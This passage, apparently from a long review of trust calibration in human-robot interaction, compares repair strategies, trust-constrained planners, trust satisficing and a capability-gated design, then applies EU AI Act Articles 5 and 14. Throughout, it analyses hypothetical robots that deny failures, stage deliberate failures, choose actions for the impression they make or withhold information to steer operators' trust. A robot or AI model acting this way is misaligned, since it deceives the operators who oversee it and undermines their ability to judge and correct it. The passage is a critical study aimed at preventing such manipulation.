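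*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) distinguishes the usual responses to a robot's failure by how they are thought to work. An explanation tells people what went wrong. An apology encourages them to forgive, and a promise moves their attention from past failures to future performance. A denial works by misinforming them. By this account, only an explanation gives operators information that could improve their estimate of the robot's capability, and a denial depends on deceiving them. An apology need not deceive, though delivering it with a sad face may suggest feelings the robot doesn't have. A promise is honest only if the engineers have fixed the fault.

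Honesty about mistakes may not always be a disadvantage. In Esterwood's simulated warehouse, after a robot had picked the wrong boxes three times, no response fully restored people's view of its ability or integrity, and denials were consistently the least effective. By contrast, the delivery-robot study discussed earlier found that denying a failure was the best way to prevent a loss of trust. That study fitted a hidden trust state to people's behaviour, while Esterwood's asked people about the robot's trustworthiness after several mistakes. A denial could plausibly work once and then stop working as mistakes accumulate, but neither study shows this directly.

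### A constraint on the planner's belief about trust

A designer can also limit how much the machine may change trust, whatever methods it uses. The planner in the self-driving car that Yu and colleagues simulated only has to meet two conditions on its belief about trust, rather than maximise trust. One is the 50% chance of high trust on arrival, so raising trust further gains nothing once that chance is safely above one half.

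The other condition is a floor meant to keep trust from falling too low. As Yu and colleagues print it, the planner counts trust as too low if 1 − *P*(trust is 1) is less than 0, where a trust of 1 is the lowest level. A probability can't exceed 1, so the floor has no effect. Replacing the first 1 in the formula with 0.2 would make the floor work by requiring the planner to avoid any situation where it estimates the probability of the lowest trust level to be above 20%.

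The same logic could express a ceiling on trust, which an arm that usually drops the glass would need. For example, it could require the probability that trust is 5 or more to be below 20% when the arm reaches for the glass. But a ceiling doesn't stop the arm from dropping bottles to lower trust, and may even make this more likely. Chen and colleagues' planner would weigh the lost bottles against the points it might save at the glass. Yu and colleagues' planner maximises only the chance of meeting the conditions, so if it could fail on purpose, it would drop every bottle on the table to improve that chance slightly.

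A planner can also meet a condition on the machine's belief without affecting the operator's trust. Suppose that shortly before arrival, the car's software estimates a 55% chance that the driver's trust is high. If the car takes a quiet road, the estimate should stay at about 55%, which meets the condition. If it takes a road with a pedestrian and the driver takes over, the estimate might fall to 40%. The condition therefore favors the quiet road, even if the driver's trust is actually low.

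To rule out misleading actions, the designer has to constrain the actions themselves. Removing the option to fail on purpose is simpler and more reliable than any formula about trust. The trust bonus for truthful advice has the same weakness as the ceiling, since it lowers the reward for reversed advice without forbidding it. But a ban on named actions doesn't cover tricks the designer hasn't thought of, such as choosing roads for the impression they make.

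### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt propose "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for the task at hand. In the earlier invented example, an operator leaves the wine glass to the arm 90% of the time once their trust reaches about 5.8 on the scale from 1 to 7. If 90% is enough, a satisficing robot would stop trying to build trust at 5.8, whereas one that maximises trust would continue to 7. For the bottles, the satisficing robot wouldn't need to build trust at all.

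If the operator's trust is too low for the task, Webb and Hunt would have the robot build or repair it. If the operator trusts the robot with something it can't do well, the robot or a teammate would lower that trust, for instance with a timely warning that the task may be too hard for the robot. They would also tell the crew before the mission how the robot makes decisions and where it may fail. Their most distinctive option is to reduce the trust the task requires by handing more control to a person under variable-autonomy rules. Nobody then has to change how much the operator trusts the robot.

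This option matters because trust can be impossible to restore. In an experiment with two robots, the researchers deliberately interrupted communications during a simulated search. One participant, who said they would have died in a real gas leak, told them, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." If the team needs a result in the next few minutes, letting that person steer the robot is probably quicker than winning them back.

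Trust can be sufficient without being calibrated. Trust of 5.8 is enough for the operator to leave the glass to the arm, whether the arm succeeds nine times in ten or drops the glass nine times in ten. Webb and Hunt rely on warnings and changes of control to deal with the unreliable arm, which work only if someone knows it is unreliable.

Aiming for sufficient trust also leaves open how the robot should achieve it. Webb and Hunt suggest ranking the possible actions by how well they worked in earlier studies, and the repair strategies they review include denials. If the robot relied on the delivery study, this ranking could lead it to deny its failures. A satisficing robot has less reason to mislead than one that maximises trust, because it gains nothing beyond the sufficient level, but misleading the operator still helps it below that level. So the aim, like the constraint, needs a rule about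 which actions are allowed.

Webb and Hunt present a framework but don't test it as a whole. They plan to have the software review its choices after a mission by simulating what would have happened if it had chosen differently. That would also be a good time for people to check how the software influenced them.

### Control by capability, information by trust

A mixed design can combine handing over control with giving honest warnings. The machine's demonstrated capability determines which tasks it may do, and the trust estimate determines only what the operator hears about the machine. The operator can still stop the machine at any time.

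At the table, the arm may take the glass only if its recorded success rate is above 75%. Otherwise, it leaves the glass alone and the display gives the reason. A clumsy arm then doesn't need to drop bottles on purpose to make the operator step in, because it already avoids the glass. If the record is good but the operator seems likely to stop the arm, the display shows how many glasses it has moved and how many it has broken.

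The arithmetic from the section on trust-following control suggests when this is better than deference. Half of the arms succeed with the glass 90% of the time, and the other half 10% of the time. Suppose operators misjudge 20% of arms and the software misjudges 10%.

| Who decides whether the arm takes the glass | Average points per glass |
|---|---|
| Operator's trust alone | −0.06 |
| Capability estimate alone | 0.42 |
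| Estimate and operator must both agree, with independent errors | 0.57 |
| Both must agree, but the operator is wrong whenever the software is | 0.33 |

The operator's veto adds 0.15 points if the operator catches mistakes that the software misses. If the operator makes all of the software's mistakes and some others, the veto stops only good arms and none of the bad ones that the software has let through, which loses 0.09 points. Operators would therefore benefit from evidence besides the software's own record, such as seeing the arm slip. Truthful messages about the record would lead operators to stop fewer good arms, but can't help them spot errors in it.

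The weak point is the capability estimate. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* explains that checking calibration directly requires independent evidence of how well the machine performs. That study had no such evidence, so it asked people whether they thought their own trust matched the system's performance. A robot's designers need test results for each kind of object, because results with bottles can't stand in for results with glasses. If the arm has no record and every success rate seems equally likely beforehand, it needs ten successes in a row with glasses before the software can be 95% sure that the rate is above 75%. If only expected points mattered, it could start earlier, since the average estimate is already 80% after three successes.

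Handling ten glasses safely on a dry day is also weak evidence of how the arm will do on a wet one. The record has to separate such conditions, which leaves fewer trials in each. An arm that may not touch glasses can't show that it has improved, so it needs a place to practise, perhaps with unbreakable copies. Otherwise the design recreates Lee and See's loop, except that the software, rather than a distrustful operator, keeps the arm from being used.

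Some decisions don't depend on success rates, such as the rescue robot's choice between watching a building and helping a civilian leave. The rule must also account for the operator's capability, as Okamura and Yamada do. An arm that fails with a quarter of the glasses may still be the better choice if the operator has an injured wrist. In such cases, a person should be able to overrule the record in either direction.

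A wrong trust estimate does less damage here than in trust-following control. The operator may see a true record they didn't need, or miss one that would have helped, but who controls the task doesn't change. That is a good reason to use the estimate this way, given how badly Srinivasan and Thomason's models inferred trust.

The design still has a gap, because the choice of messages can influence interventions and, through them, the score. In the armour study by Akash and colleagues, participants made every decision and the software chose only how much to show them, which is close to the information half of the mixed design. When the robot recommended heavy armour, the planner with equal weights for accuracy and speed always acted to raise trust, because participants lost only four seconds if they followed that advice when it was wrong. In some situations it chose the least informative display,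 which was truthful but left out information, because that display was the most likely to keep trust high.

A fixed message rule would close most of this gap. The software would show the record on request, and also whenever estimated trust and capability differed by more than, say, 20 percentage points. It would use the same wording whether the operator trusted the arm too much or too little, so the trust estimate would affect only when the software brought up the record. None of the studies above tests the whole design, and a test would need arms of different quality and conditions that change during the task.

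### What EU law forbids and requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers both hidden influence and overreliance. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has prohibited selling, putting into service or using an AI system that applies subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if three conditions are met. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must cause the person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The decision must cause significant harm to that person or others, or be reasonably likely to.

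The European Commission published guidelines on the Act's prohibitions in February 2025. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means. According to the Commission, the prohibition can apply to a system that manipulates people even if nobody intended it to, for instance because it learned to do so in training. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission says the prohibition doesn't cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Quitting may be unpleasant, but the Commission doesn't consider this significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

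A court would probably find that the arm that drops bottles on purpose meets the first conditions. The drops give the operator false evidence about the arm, and it doesn't matter that the planner found the strategy by itself. In the earlier invented example, the staged failures raise the chance that a trusting operator stops the arm at the glass from 17% to 85%, so many operators would make a decision they would not otherwise have made. One could argue about whether a false belief about bottles appreciably impairs a decision about a glass, but the drops are meant to influence that decision.

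The last condition is probably not met. The operator moves a wine glass by hand and it doesn't break, so the operator, like the smoker, is better off. A few dropped plastic bottles are not significant harm. Article 5 therefore seems to allow a staged failure that would count as manipulation under most of the definitions discussed earlier.

The answer could change with the stakes. If the arm dropped things on purpose in a hospital so that a nurse would lift a patient alone, and either of them got hurt, the harm condition could be met. Reversed advice could also be a problem. At the site with a 10% chance of a threat, it leaves a distrustful, contrary operator exposed to a threat without protective gear about 7% of the time, compared with about 3% for sincere advice. Someone injured under such a scheme has a much stronger case than the owner of the bottles. However, the Act doesn't cover systems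 used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would exclude many missions of this kind.

Article 14 is more useful against miscalibrated trust because it doesn't require harm. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include certain uses listed in the Act and some products that already need an outside safety assessment. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much), and override or stop the system. An arm that fakes some of its limitations makes the real ones harder to understand, so staged failures in a high-risk robot would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, even if they helped the team. It would also be hard to reconcile the override requirement with a robot that ignores nine out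 of ten conflicting orders because its operator generally trusts it.

Article 14 mentions overreliance but not undertrust, and it doesn't prescribe a method. Cues like those of Okamura and Yamada would be one way to comply. Article 14's duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A robot arm that clears tables at home may belong to neither group, in which case Article 14 would never apply to it.
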